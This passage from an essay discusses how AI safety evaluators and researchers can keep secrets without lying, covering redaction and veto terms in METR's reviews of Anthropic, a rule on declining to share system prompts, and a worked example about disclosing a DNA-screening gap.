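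Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence fairly reported its best guess. But a factor of 1.2 is also less than 2, and readers couldn't tell that the company was so unsure. This mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. "Close to 2, and possibly above it" would have kept the exact figures secret and given readers a more accurate belief.

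### Letting an inspector in

Outsiders have more reason to believe an account of secret evidence from someone who has seen it and doesn't work for the company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the summer and autumn of 2026 studying how fast its research was accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data, and took no payment from the company except free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

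Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could see the conclusion but little of the evidence for it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That may be a good safety reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't separate the two motives. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

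Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that when inspectors publish only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the inspection was done well, so a company could get away with choosing friendly inspectors. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions as well. She admits that no investigation can publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

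An inspector can at least tell readers how much the redacted parts matter. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts of Anthropic's report with and without redactions, so it could compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

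The inspector needs permission to say such things. For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. The terms for the October review were worse, because Anthropic could redact any part of it or veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed these terms and said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had not changed any conclusions during the company's review.

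A veto is more dangerous than a redaction because it leaves no gap for readers to notice. If a company commissioned five reviews and vetoed the two most critical, the public would see three favorable reviews, and each could truthfully state that the company had redacted nothing. An inspector can prevent this by announcing the review before it starts and keeping the right to say that someone blocked it.

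### Turning down the job

These methods work only if the employer allows them. A researcher who expects a job to require misleading people can decline it, or accept it only on terms that let her stay honest. Epoch's trouble with FrontierMath began when it signed a contract without such terms.

Before a safety researcher accepts a confidentiality agreement, she can ask what she would have to tell outsiders if a test went badly. She might agree to keep any result secret but refuse to deny one. She can also ask for a time limit, since it is much easier to keep quiet for three months than forever, and the temptation to lie usually grows as more people ask.

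An evaluator who declines may lose her influence over the project, and the employer may hire someone with fewer scruples. This is a reason to take a difficult job and do it well, but a poor reason to tell the lies herself. People will believe a misleading report more readily from an evaluator known to be honest than from someone they already distrust.

Refusing to deceive works best when a researcher does it early. If she resigns the week after a failed test, people will wonder why, and her departure may reveal the secret she promised to keep. In classified work, she may not learn that there is a cover story until after she has joined. She can still tell the security officer before she joins that she will keep secrets but won't tell outsiders a false story, and let the government decide whether it wants her.

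### A rule written for an AI system

Companies that build products on Anthropic's AI system, Claude, often give it instructions that customers don't see, called a system prompt. They may want to keep these secret from competitors. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, allows Claude to decline to share a system prompt, but not to lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, even with technically true statements. So Claude may say that it can't share its instructions, but it may not claim that it has none.

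Similarly, under the constitution, a company can have Claude decline to say which model a product runs on, but Claude should not deny being Claude.

A customer who gets the refusal knows that someone else has shaped the answers and can allow for that. The refusal reveals very little, because most people who know how these products work would assume there were instructions anyway. Refusing is usually harder for researchers. Often the secret is that a test failed, so saying "I can't share the result of the test that failed" would reveal it.

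Nor is the rule a guarantee. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

### What three researchers could say

Each bad answer in the running example has an honest replacement, but the best one depends on what the speaker has to protect. Suppose a journalist asks three people whether testing has found anything serious, and each knows of a failure. The first is a company employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The second is a government scientist who found the failure in a classified test. The third is a university biosecurity researcher who has found prompts that get dangerous biological advice from a model already on sale.

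| Bad answer | Company employee | Cleared government scientist | Biosecurity researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No comment", but only when the news is bad | "I don't discuss unreleased models, even when they do well." | "I don't discuss which models we test or what we find." | "I don't discuss any study until I've told the developer the results." |
| A report that lists only the passes | "The company chose which results to include, so don't treat this as a full list." | "This summary covers unclassified tests only." | "The paper gives every model's score. I left out the prompts because they would help an attacker." |
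| "The model we released passed every test." | "That one passed. I don't discuss the others, so please don't take this as an answer about them." | "The published results are for released models. I can't say whether we've tested any others." | "Two of the three models refused every request. I'll name the third when its developer has fixed it." |
| "Testing was delayed by a hardware fault." | "I don't discuss schedules." | "I don't discuss schedules." | "I'm holding the paper back for a security reason, which I'll explain when it comes out." |
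| "No." | "I don't answer questions about test results, good or bad." | "I can neither confirm nor deny that." | "Yes. The developer knows, and I won't give details until there's a fix." |

The employee's and the scientist's replies are honest only if they describe real habits. An employee who boasted about a good result last month should wait for a quiet month before starting such a policy.

The biosecurity researcher can say much more than the other two because only the prompts are dangerous. The government scientist can say the least, since even the fact that a test took place may be classified. If the biosecurity researcher gave the scientist's answer, "I can neither confirm nor deny", she would be hiding a problem that the model's users have good reason to know about.

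### When every honest answer leaks

Sometimes a speaker has answered a question too often to decline it now without giving the secret away. Suppose another biosecurity researcher tests the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. Every spring a journalist asks her whether anyone has got past it, and for three years she has truthfully said no. This spring she has found a gap, and the companies need six weeks to close it.

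Answering "yes" reveals the gap. Answering "I can't discuss that" comes close to revealing it, because she has always discussed it before. If she doesn't return the call, the journalist will wonder why. Suppose the journalist thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a gap in any given year, and a 10 percent chance that the researcher would refuse to answer for an unrelated reason, such as a new university policy. Out of 1,000 such calls, she would refuse 50 times when there was a gap and 95 times when there wasn't. A refusal therefore raises the journalist's estimate of the chance of a gap from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

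The researcher can tell the journalist the secret in confidence and ask her to wait six weeks before publishing, as the CIA's director asked editors to hold the story of the sunken submarine. That confines the leak to one person, if the journalist agrees and keeps her word. Otherwise the researcher has to choose between leaking something and lying. A cleverly worded true answer won't help, because any wording that left the journalist sure the screening was sound would also be deceptive.

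If a journalist asks a researcher whether companies' order screening has a gap, and she knows that it does, she should normally decline to comment, even though this hints at the answer. An attacker who reads that she declined will suspect a gap but won't know how to exploit it, and she can warn the companies to check unusual orders by hand until it is closed. If she says "No", laboratories may rely on screening that she knows is faulty. The journalist will also find out about the lie when the companies announce the repair, and won't believe her afterwards.

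The answer could be different if the gap were so simple that anyone who suspected it could find it within a day, and many people might die as a result. She would then be closer to the householder with the murderer at the door, and a lie might be justified if she had no other way to keep people safe. She would owe the journalist and the laboratories an explanation as soon as the gap was closed.

She could have avoided most of this three years earlier. When the journalist first called, she had nothing to hide and could have said, "I publish my results every July, and I don't discuss them before then."
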